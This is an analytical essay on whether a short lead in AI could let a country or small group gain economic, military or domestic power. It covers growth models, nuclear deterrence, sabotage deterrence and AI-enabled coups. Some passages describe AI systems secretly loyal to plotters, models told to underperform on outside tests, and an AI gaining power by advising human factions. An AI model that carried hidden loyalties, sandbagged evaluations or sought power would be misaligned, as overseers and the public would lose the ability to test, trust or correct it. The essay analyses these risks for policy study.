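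At the other end of the range, an f of −0.30 halves a technology gap in about 2.3 years. Chinese developers match American models within months, but that doesn't rule out such a slow rate, because a follower can also stay close by doing good research of its own. In the simplest version of Gan's model, a lag of six months fits a copying rate of 0.30 a year if the follower's own research runs at 85 percent of the leader's pace. If it runs at only half the leader's pace, copying has to be more than three times as fast to keep the lag at six months, which means halving a gap in about eight months. Many followers have around a tenth of the leaders' compute, so the eight-month halving time is probably closer to the truth for AI models.

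Copying at that speed would stop the leader from pulling away through reinvestment. With k and μ near the middle of their ranges, reinvestment can widen the gap only if β is above about 0.6 when f is −0.15, and above 3.7 when f is −1. Sytsma sampled β only up to 1.

However, T stands for the productivity of a whole economy, including its factories, drugs and business methods. Sytsma based his slower rates on research into how quickly industrial knowledge loses value, typically about 15 percent a year. A rival might copy a chatbot in six months and still need years to copy what the leader's engineers had built with it. The range for f is probably too slow for AI models but may be reasonable for the economy around them.

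Sytsma acknowledges that there is no evidence for the values of the parameters β and ρ, so he varied both from 0 to 1. He also left out allies, third countries and any loss of control over the AI. If AI can't fully replace people, incomes can still diverge, but the gap may grow faster or slower depending on how widely each side already uses AI.

### Can a follower act late?

Sytsma next asked whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap if it waited until the leader was five times as rich. He tested two policies. Denial slows the leader's research and limits its hardware, for instance through controls on advanced chips. Containment discourages other countries from adopting the leader's AI. For runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, the table shows how often each policy prevented it for the full 20 years.

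| Policy | Strength | With self-improving technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed against self-improving technology, it still caused a delay, but only of about 1.3 years on average. Without self-improvement, the average delay was almost seven years.

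Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this best for self-improving technology, where strong denial succeeded about 25 percent of the time if the follower acted early. Without self-improvement, force also matters a lot, since strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial when both started equally late.

The low success rates against self-improvement may also reflect the small size of the policies more than the difficulty of the problem. Strong denial lowers f by 0.06, so it can stop technology from improving itself only when f starts between 0 and 0.06. Those cases make up 12 percent of the positive range for f, which is very close to the 11.5 percent success rate, and the weaker versions show a similar match. A policy that lowered f by 0.2 would presumably have succeeded much more often, though nobody knows how a follower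 could achieve that.

Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. In the obvious real example, American chip controls, the leader is restricting the follower. A country with a fifth of the leader's income may have few comparable ways to restrict the leader.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In August 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate the world economy just by growing faster, without attacking anyone. He called his conclusions tentative.

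If two countries both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. Davidson expects AGI and robots to change this, because a country could use its output to make more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output to make still more workers. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. In his simplest equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a country that is 50 percent bigger also grows 50 percent faster. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

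When growth accelerates, a constant lag in time becomes a growing gap in output, just as it does for AI capability. If two countries follow the same growth path, with one L months behind the other, and output doubles every d months, the leader's output is 2^(L/d) times the follower's.

| Output doubles every | Leader's output if the follower is 6 months behind | Leader's output if the follower is 2 years behind |
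|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 1.01 times | 1.06 times |
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | nearly 17 million times |

In Davidson's example, the leader's economy starts out 50 percent larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. If output then doubled every two years for 14 years, the leader would be seven doublings ahead and produce over 99 percent of the two countries' combined output. For a six-month lead to have the same effect, output would have to double about every 26 days. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks may eventually be physically possible, but a short lead in AI would have to last until growth became that fast.

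### Trade, suppliers and embargoes

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries had the same technology and traded among themselves, their bloc would be three times as large as the United States and would outgrow it. Davidson accepts this and concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

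He thinks the leader in AI could reach that size. Britain's share of the world economy rose from 1 percent to 8 percent as it industrialised. If American output also grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce over 70 percent of world output. The United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half.

The comparison with Britain is weaker than it looks, because Britain's share of world output took from 1500 to 1900 to rise eightfold. Even then, the first country to industrialise produced less than a tenth of the world's output. An alliance that already produces half could more plausibly become dominant, but its members would have to agree to exclude everyone else and stay united.

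No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips pass through many countries during production, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make the most advanced chip-making machines itself. Davidson replies that a leader with most of the world's output could manage without these suppliers. Even if ending trade cut every country's output to a third for a time, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could also separate gradually, or use its strong position to get a trade deal that let it keep growing faster than its partners. The leader might accept a few weeks of slower growth in exchange for permanent dominance.

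This reply assumes the break hurts everyone equally, but a leader that depended heavily on imported chip-making machines would suffer more than countries that didn't. The leader's bargaining position also depends on how long its lead will last. If a rival will have equally good AI in six months, a supplier like ASML can refuse a bad offer and wait.

Other countries could also stop trading with the leader before it stops trading with them. Davidson's reply applies to such an embargo only once the leader has more than half of world output. Before then, a united rest of the world would be the larger bloc and could outgrow the leader instead. But these countries would have to act early, and each would give up access to the world's best AI.

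### Can the leader stop others from copying?

Davidson finds the objection about diffusion the most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century, partly because they could adopt technology that others had already invented. Rivals of a leader in AI can likewise copy its technology by distilling any AI it sells and by buying its robots and taking them apart.

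Other countries may not have to copy American AI to benefit from it. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by selling their services abroad, for example to German manufacturers. The AI would show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. American companies might keep much of the profit, but if several of them competed for the business, their German customers could keep most of it.

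An American company that makes such a sale gets all the revenue, while the loss of national advantage is spread over the whole country, so companies will keep selling unless the government stops them. For this reason, Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the world only if it tried hard, was internally well coordinated and accepted being poorer for a while. Many Americans would also object to shutting out friendly democracies. He considers two cases in which a attempt to outgrow others might happen anyway. In one, a small group that wants to dominate seizes power. In the other, the United States and its allies try to outgrow authoritarian countries, extending the controls they already place on chips.

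As with AI research, the effort this would take depends on whether copying speeds up along with invention. Copies made by human engineers might be obsolete before they were finished, but followers who could rent AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy much faster. Chip controls alone therefore wouldn't be enough for a leader that wants to outgrow the others. It would also have to restrict access to its best AI and to the products it designs, and give up even more revenue.

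Davidson also considers whether a winning bloc might break up. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. But a government can only do that if it stays stronger than the companies and individuals who own most of the AI.

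### Making a temporary lead permanent

Growth must eventually slow as technology approaches its physical limits. Followers could then catch up, even if the leader had reached 90 percent of world output. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could prevent this by taking unclaimed resources, above all in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology.

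If countries claimed space resources in proportion to their output, the leader would keep its 90 percent share but not increase it. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60 percent of world output might end up with more than 99 percent of the resources. Davidson doesn't know which is more likely. In either case, the leader has to build an industry in space while it is still ahead. Rivals who understood the stakes would have good reason to object, but Davidson deliberately left military intervention out of the analysis.

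Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the rest of the world, though this is less likely. It would first need to gain a monopoly on the best AI, then acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before losing that monopoly. He estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

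The length of the lead determines how fast the company's capital must grow. Going from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes between eight and nine doublings. With a six-month monopoly, capital would have to double every three weeks, while a two-year monopoly would allow nearly three months per doubling. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that a software explosion could make faster doubling more plausible, because the company would be using far more capable AI to design its robots. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening, and officials would have strong reasons to intervene once they saw a private company building that much industry.

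### Does wide adoption matter more than being first?

The political scientist Ding (2024) argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* that countries gain economic power mainly by using a new technology throughout their economies, and that who invents it matters much less. He also uses the term "diffusion", but for a technology's spread within a country, which is closer to deployment in Sytsma's model than to copying by a rival.

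Ding draws on two industrial revolutions. Britain invented much of the machinery that transformed cotton textiles, but economic historians now give more weight to the use of iron machinery across many British industries. Britain's rivals had better higher education for scientists and engineers, but Britain's mechanics' institutes taught practical skills to far more people. Later, the United States overtook Britain in productivity without making the world's most sophisticated machinery. It used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, and by 1907 American manufacturers had more than twice as much machine power per worker as British or German ones.

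By the same standard, Ding considered the United States better placed than China. China ranked 83rd on one index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Only 29 Chinese universities employed a researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. Ding's earlier testimony, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), concluded that China was far from a scientific and technological superpower once its ability to spread technology was taken into account. He also told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) that this ability can predict long-term growth better than a country's record of invention.

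These measures are rough, and a count of universities is weak evidence of how well hospitals and factories use AI. Sytsma's newsletter summary, by contrast, cites China's proven capacity to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale as a possible route to an advantage without the best models. Even if Ding is right that adoption matters most, it is still unclear which country that favours.

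In Sytsma's simulations, the leader never starts out behind in deployment, so they don't test Ding's argument. But his equations show what could happen if it did. Suppose one country's technology is 22 percent better than its rival's (T = 0.2), but it gets only two-thirds as much from deploying AI (D = −0.4). With fast investment and enough hardware, the rival is about 22 percent richer (Y = −0.2) despite its worse technology.

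Ding expects AI to spread through the economy over decades. If he is right, a lead of months hardly matters. A country that started six months late but took 15 years to adopt AI would finish well ahead of one that started first but took 20. The main reason to doubt this timescale is AGI, which could plan the conversion of a factory, train the staff or replace them, and do much of the work itself. Earlier technologies needed people for all of that. But AGI would still need machines, electricity and customers willing to change how they work, and a country with the best AI could be slow to provide them.

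## Would a lead of months give one state power over others?

An army, like an economy, gains nothing from a better AI model until it uses the model. To field a new weapon developed with AI, it has to design and test the weapon, build enough of it, train people to use it and move it into position. AI can help most easily with the design. The later steps need factories, materials and soldiers, and a leader only months ahead may not finish them before its rivals have equally good AI.

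### From a better model to a better weapon

Large weapons take much longer to build than any measured AI lead has lasted. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Software reaches its users much sooner. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht mentions early press reports that the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, might have begun using the model for hacking operations while adversaries still had no access.

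Most weapons fall between these extremes. The table uses invented figures, in months, for a new type of military drone.

| Step | Without advanced AI | AI speeds up design and testing | AI also speeds up factories and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Production | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Training and deployment | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 43 | 25 |

Designing the drone 12 times as fast and testing it twice as fast saves less than a third of the total time. Simulations could replace some test flights, but engineers would still have to learn how the drone copes with bad weather and radio jamming. The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even if AGI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would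 need to make countless small decisions to set up the factories to build it, and thousands more to make it work in an army.

A slow conversion doesn't cancel a lead. If a rival gets equally good AI six months later and then takes just as long over each step, it fields its drone six months after the leader. The leader's advantage then depends on how many drones it can build in those six months. At 10,000 a month, it would have 60,000 before the rival had any. But a rival that could build 20,000 a month would catch up six months after starting production. A country with the best AI and mediocre factories could lose its advantage quickly, and its rivals might see its new factories being built and start preparing.

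Other advantages need no new factories. A better model can find flaws in an opponent's software, search satellite images, help commanders decide faster and improve an army's existing drones through a software update. A short lead is most likely to help in these areas, but the gains may not last. Victims of a hacking attack, for example, repair the flaw once they find it. According to Lawfare, even before the digital era weapons spread rapidly to any country able to build them, and AI capabilities are likely to spread faster.

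### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. Within a month it had dropped two on Japan, and Japan surrendered days later. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, so for just over four years the United States was the only country with the most powerful weapon yet made.

The arsenal grew slowly after that. The United States still had fewer than 100 bombs in 1948, each roughly as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT, and it didn't mass-produce them until after 1950. Fairly slow bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters and anti-aircraft guns.

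The American nuclear monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control over Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, but historians disagree about whether the bomb was the reason, since Stalin may never have planned to invade.

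People also disagree about whether the United States could have dominated the world if it had tried. In the discussion below KatjaGrace's summary, one reader argued that it could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year and built more bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities wouldn't have crippled it. That reader added that it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The reply is convincing for 1945 and 1946, when the United States had very few bombs, but less so for the end of the decade.

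The United States didn't try, but that is weak evidence that it would have failed. A third reader noted that a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of world domination or destruction.

AI could give its first owner a more useful monopoly in some ways than the atomic bomb gave the United States. Every bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, while a developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as training finishes. AI can also help design many other weapons. But thieves can copy a model, unlike a bomb, and leads in AI last only months. If AI made both military development and factory production ten times as fast, a five-month lead would be worth about as much as the American nuclear monopoly. China and Russia could also retaliate with nuclear weapons today, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1945.

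### When a small force won

Small forces with better technology have sometimes defeated much larger states. The reader who argued that the United States could have dominated the world also cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions.

Others objected that technology explains only part of these victories. The Spanish took rulers hostage and accidentally brought diseases the local people had no immunity to. They also had far more than a few hundred fighters, because local enemies of the two empires joined them, wrongly expecting to keep a privileged position afterwards.

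Kokotajlo replied that the local allies don't invalidate the comparison, because an AI seeking power could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge afterward. A state with better AI might likewise gain control of another country by backing one side in its civil war.

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires show that a small force can win, but the outcome depended on divisions among Spain's enemies as well as on Spanish weapons. Spain's lead in steel, ships and guns was also worth centuries of development, and neither empire had any experience of such an opponent. The United States and China are only months apart in AI and watch each other constantly, so the conquests are poor evidence that a lead of months would be enough to give one state power over the other.

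### What nuclear retaliation prevents

A state with nuclear weapons can still punish an attacker after losing most of its army. Fearon argues that as long as such a state could destroy some of the attacker's cities, it would be dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones were. To escape this danger, the state leading in AI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise first strike and stop any that survived.

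The attack would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and each has a 1 percent chance of surviving the first strike and hitting a city. If these chances are independent, the attacker has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of losing at least one city. If each warhead's chance were 0.1 percent, the risk would still be about 26 percent. Fearon adds that nobody could test the plan in advance. The rival could also use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities beforehand.

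But warheads may not fail independently, because one flaw in a command network could disable many of them at once. *Against racing to AGI* lists attacks on command systems among the ways AI might undermine deterrence, along with intelligence work that locates missiles and submarines. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large AI lead could end the nuclear balance, and that a successful first strike might start and finish a war within hours. The winner could then demand almost anything. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written about AI and nuclear deterrence, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that such a state might have an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce its adversaries.

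The slow pace of military construction could hurt the defender as well as the attacker. If AI found a weakness in a submarine that took 11 years to build, the navy couldn't quickly replace it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* says it is unclear whether any credible modification would protect existing systems. Fearon answers that a threatened state has many other ways to deliver a bomb.

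Fearon has the better argument if the lead lasts only months. The leader would have to find a weakness, build whatever it needed to exploit it, and risk its own cities on an untested plan, all before the rival caught up. His argument is weaker if an intelligence explosion compresses decades of research into those months, because then nobody can predict with much confidence what the leader could do.

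Nuclear weapons protect a state's vital interests better than its lesser ones. A government that could destroy its opponent's cities would have little reason to give up its own independence. But it probably wouldn't risk nuclear war over a tariff or a fishing ground, so a leading state with a stronger army and better hackers might win many smaller disputes. The leading state could demand much more from a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them to defend it.

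Even if a lead in AI made one state far stronger than others, that state might not get what it wanted. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to impose its will. In Afghanistan and Iraq, however, American forces and their allies overthrew each government within about two months, but then failed to establish the lasting order they wanted. A leader that only wanted to remove a hostile government or wreck its AI programme would have an easier task than one that wanted to rule the country.

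### Would rivals wait?

A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to act first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner domination. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with covert operations to spoil training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

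The proposal's clearest trigger for sabotage is fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, leaving rivals time to intervene. They also argue that frontier projects are easy targets because the data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and the chips come through fragile supply chains.

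Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. AI improves in small steps, so a rival has no obvious moment to strike, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. The rival also may not know how advanced a secret project is, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also covers. The victim of an attack could rebuild or train its models elsewhere. Sabotage might also start a war, since American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

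Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. No enemy has taken down the American power grid, even though the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response. This is weak evidence, because enemies may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

Whether rivals could act in time depends on the speed of the takeoff. In Eth and Davidson's model, an intelligence explosion could be over within a few months. A foreign government would need to detect it, agree that it was dangerous and carry out the sabotage within that time. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the process might take only days or weeks. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, any plan to stop dangerous projects by force assumes that outsiders can monitor some stage of progress and interrupt it before AI becomes smarter than people.

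Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state threatened with sabotage loses its project whether it gives it up or has it destroyed. Unless defying the threat would bring further losses, the state may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to stop. This comes close to admitting that sabotage might only delay a determined leader, though a six-month delay would be enough for rivals to catch up with a leader that is six months ahead.

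In reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of the proposal argued that rivals would have less reason to attack if they expected to stay close to the leader. The defender added that stealing the leader's weights could serve the same purpose as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. The danger would be greatest when a rival expected a gap of months to become a huge difference in capability and saw no way to steal the model.

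*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, a rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence and might attack with hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The leader avoids this danger only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project, or still think they can win, in which case the leader can't be sure of winning either.

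Some researchers conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a state gives mutual restraint a value of 3, racing alone 2, a race between both states 1, and holding back while the other races 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, restraint has an expected value of 3p and racing has 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one-half. Inspections could therefore prevent a race by making each state more confident that the other is holding back.

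Such inspections might be very hard to arrange. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. The evidence so far supports Vaynman and Volpe, because the most capable models, which companies built for ordinary customers, have also turned out to be good at hacking.

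Governments will act on what they believe, even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to that collection, warns that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) therefore recommends making America's AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. A state confident that it could survive a few months in second place has less reason to race or to attack the leader.

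### Power through dependence

A leader can also put pressure on other countries by refusing to sell them its AI. Leicht counts 193 countries without a frontier developer, and thinks they could end up on a "permanent periphery", richer than today but with little influence over the countries that have the best AI. American developers and officials have three reasons to restrict sales: to prevent distillation, prevent misuse, and save scarce computing power for American customers.

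In 2026, the American government showed foreign customers that it could cut off their access to an American AI model. Anthropic's first group of partners for Claude Mythos Preview included no company or government outside the United States, and the American government intervened when Anthropic wanted to expand access. An executive order then gave the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. Soon afterwards, the administration used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, which effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5 for a time.

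Leicht fears that even a permanent two-month delay could quickly compound. That depends on how fast the economy is growing. If output doubled every three months, a country two months ahead would produce 59 percent more than the country behind it, but at ordinary rates of growth the delay would hardly matter to most businesses.

A lead of months could matter much more in direct contests between AI systems, such as hacking or financial trading, than in other uses, because how good a model needs to be in a contest depends on the opponent's model. A bank with last year's AI may not defend itself well against hackers using this year's, even though a hospital can do very well with the older AI.

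A country that loses access to American models could still use open-weight ones, which trailed the best closed models by roughly half a year in 2026. Nobody can revoke a model once a country has downloaded it. Leicht replies that the leader's advantage in chips is growing and that Chinese companies seem to be giving up on open releases. If he is right, open-weight models will become a worse substitute, although the lag between Chinese and American models showed no clear trend in 2026.

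Two RAND papers suggest that early access matters less than Leicht thinks. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, weighs the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption against the gains, so a country that manages these risks well could come out ahead of one that adopted AI sooner. Neither argument applies to a country that can't get good AI at all.

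Leicht advises these countries not to build a complete AI industry of their own. He thinks they can't catch up in a free market, and that protecting a weaker domestic product would make their other industries less competitive until those needed protection too. He would prefer them to offer land, electricity and money for American-owned data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models. They could also strengthen their hold on goods that AI developers need, such as Dutch chip-making machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips.

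These deals would leave the countries dependent on the United States, as Leicht accepts, but would make the United States somewhat dependent on them too. The harder a country was to replace, the more protection its deal would give it. A country hosting 2 percent of an American company's computing power could do little if the United States broke the agreement. If several allies together hosted a third of it and the United States cut them off, the company would lose a large part of its business and its research would slow, which could shorten the lead that had made the threat effective.

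## Could a lead let a small group take power at home?

A lead too short to defeat another country might still be enough to take over the leader's own country, because courts, legislatures and competing companies don't have the army, and sometimes nuclear weapons, that a foreign government can use to defend itself. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company might seize power with very few human supporters.

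They use "coup" for both sudden takeovers and the slow removal of checks on an elected leader. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that more than 200 military coups succeeded worldwide in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. Elected leaders have had more success than militaries at dismantling established democracies. His main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power. The checks on the presidency disappeared over the next 10 to 20 years.

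### The argument from exclusive access

The part of their argument that depends on a lead has four premises: AI becomes better than the best human experts at work that helps people seize power, one project gets well ahead of the others, a few people control access to its best systems, and nobody else can detect or counter what those people are doing.

The work in the first premise includes weapons design, political strategy, persuasion and hacking. Forethought's report is about AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and much of the danger comes from how many copies a company could run. By 2030 that might be millions or billions, each working almost five times as many hours a year as an American employee. If a developer could run 100 million expert-level copies, an executive who secretly diverted 1 percent of the computing power would have a million expert planners. AI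 may become good at political strategy later than at the other skills. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson said that studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, but that strategy is harder to train because there is no quick automatic test of whether a political plan worked.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar support the second premise with three reasons why the number of frontier projects might shrink: training costs are rising, the first project to automate AI research could race ahead, and a government might merge its country's projects into one. Automating AI research first could turn a short lead into a huge one. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. At 14 ECI points a year, that is 42 points, more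 than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5. Even if the next project were only a few months behind, there could be a year in which, as Davidson told 80,000 Hours, there is "really only one game in town".

The second premise was false in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were level on public models. Forethought's report also mentions a trend toward more projects. The models that cost most to train came from four groups before 2020 and from more than twenty since then. Forethought thinks the reasons to expect fewer projects are stronger, but that view depends heavily on automation or a government merger.

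The third premise concerns people inside the leading project. Companies already keep dangerous AI abilities from the public, and they may come to keep them from most employees too. A chief executive could demand an exemption by citing productivity, and a senior official could do so by citing national security. At present, a developer has to give hundreds of researchers access to its best models so they can do their work. If AI systems replaced those researchers, the executives might be the only people with access.

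That would also remove many of the people who might notice a plot, which supports the fourth premise. The plotters could also instruct a model to do badly on outside tests. When Forethought published the report, developers had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do. California's law has since required summaries of the risks, but outsiders might not learn much from them. Even if legislators discovered the plot, they would still need some way to stop it.

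### A lead over whom?

For a group trying to take power at home, the lead that matters is over domestic opponents and overseers. Suppose the best American project and the best Chinese project both score 170 on the ECI, while the best AI available to Congress, the courts, the press and other American companies scores 150. The United States has no lead over China, but the American project is 20 points ahead at home. If instead China's best system scored 150 and everyone in the United States could use a system that scored 170, the United States would lead China by 20 points, but the project would have no lead at home.

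A government trying to increase its country's lead over foreign rivals could accidentally give one company a lead at home. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the US government closes five rival projects to help OpenBrain stay ahead of China, which also removes the American companies most able to check what OpenBrain is doing.

Foreign models can reduce a domestic lead. Even if every American developer refused to sell them access, an American court or newspaper could download a Chinese open-weight model about half a year behind the frontier. The model would help them analyse documents or find flaws in software, but it wouldn't give the court armed force to back its rulings.

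A domestic lead can also belong to one branch of government. The American executive order of 2026 gave the government up to 30 days with frontier models before their release. If that access stays within the executive branch, the President's staff are briefly ahead of Congress and the courts. If AI progresses at 14 ECI points a year, a 30-day lead is about one point. If progress were nine times as fast, as in Davidson's four-month scenario, the lead would be about ten points. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said she was excited about giving several branches of government the best AI systems. That would close this kind of gap.

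### Routes that need no lead

Forethought's report describes two risk factors besides exclusive access. AI systems might be openly loyal to the head of an institution, or secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve everyone. The table shows how much of a domestic lead each factor requires.

| Risk factor | Lead needed at home | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI in the army and government | None | Courts, legislators and officials can object before deployment |
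| Secretly loyal AI | A lead over the people testing it, or information they lack | Somebody may discover the loyalty |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | A large one, lasting until it produces real power | Rivals catch up, and new forces take time to build |

A robot army openly built to obey the president is dangerous because it can't refuse illegal orders the way human soldiers can. The robots have to be good enough to replace soldiers, but they don't have to be better than anyone else's. Opponents could have equally capable AI and still have no way to install it in the army's robots. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state could succeed this way without brilliant advice from AI, because the strategy is obvious. The head of state would only have to insist that military AI follow the commander-in-chief, and win that argument.

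Whether plotters could hide an AI system's secret loyalty to them depends mostly on their advantage over the people testing it. Having better AI than the testers would help, but so would denying them access to the training data or the model's internals. A company with no lead over its rivals could therefore still deceive a government that examined its systems only from the outside.

Exclusive access is the only one of the three that is itself a lead, and Davidson found it "a lot less clear" that it could work alone. He thought its most obvious use would be to get advice on putting loyal systems into the army and government. The alternative is to design and build a new force outside the army, which would require AI so good that a few automated factories would be enough. Davidson described the claims behind this as closer to science fiction.

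### Is one dominant project much worse than several?

A Forethought paper argues that the risk is significantly higher with a single frontier project, but still serious with several. If there were only one, no outsiders would be equally skilled at examining its systems. The army and the ministries would depend on it for all their AI, so one hidden loyalty could affect all the AI they use. The project would also have less commercial reason to share its best models.

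Davidson told AXRP that having two companies would provide much of the protection. Each could examine the other's models for hidden loyalties, and the army could let one company's AI control a robot and the other's shut the robot down. If each company had an independent 10 percent chance of having compromised its system, the chance that both had would be 1 percent.

The chances are not independent if the same president puts pressure on both companies. A president could ask each of them for AI without safeguards, and a company that refused might lose the contract to one that agreed. Davidson thought several companies would be in a weak position to bargain with a determined executive branch. A second company is therefore a poor defence against a president, even though it is a good one against the head of the first company.

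How the second company uses its models also matters. If both companies kept their best systems for their own executives, the public would be as far behind as with one company. Davidson thought a single national project, carefully designed to prevent coups, could be safer than the barely regulated companies of 2025, but that several regulated projects would probably be safer still. This seems right as long as regulators can see how each company and the government use their most capable models.

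### Objections

As Forethought's note on world government argues, a government can use force against a company that becomes dangerous. The export controls that interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 support this point, because Anthropic could not ignore them.

The objection is strong against a company, which would have to build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the government buys and keep it hidden. Davidson told AXRP that somebody might run a new kind of test on a stored model five years later and discover the loyalty. He also expected an automated army to consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling different equipment, with contractors and security staff checking the designs. Keeping secret control of all of them might prove impossible. The objection is much weaker against a head of state, who already commands the army and can use the government's authority over companies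 to obtain their AI.

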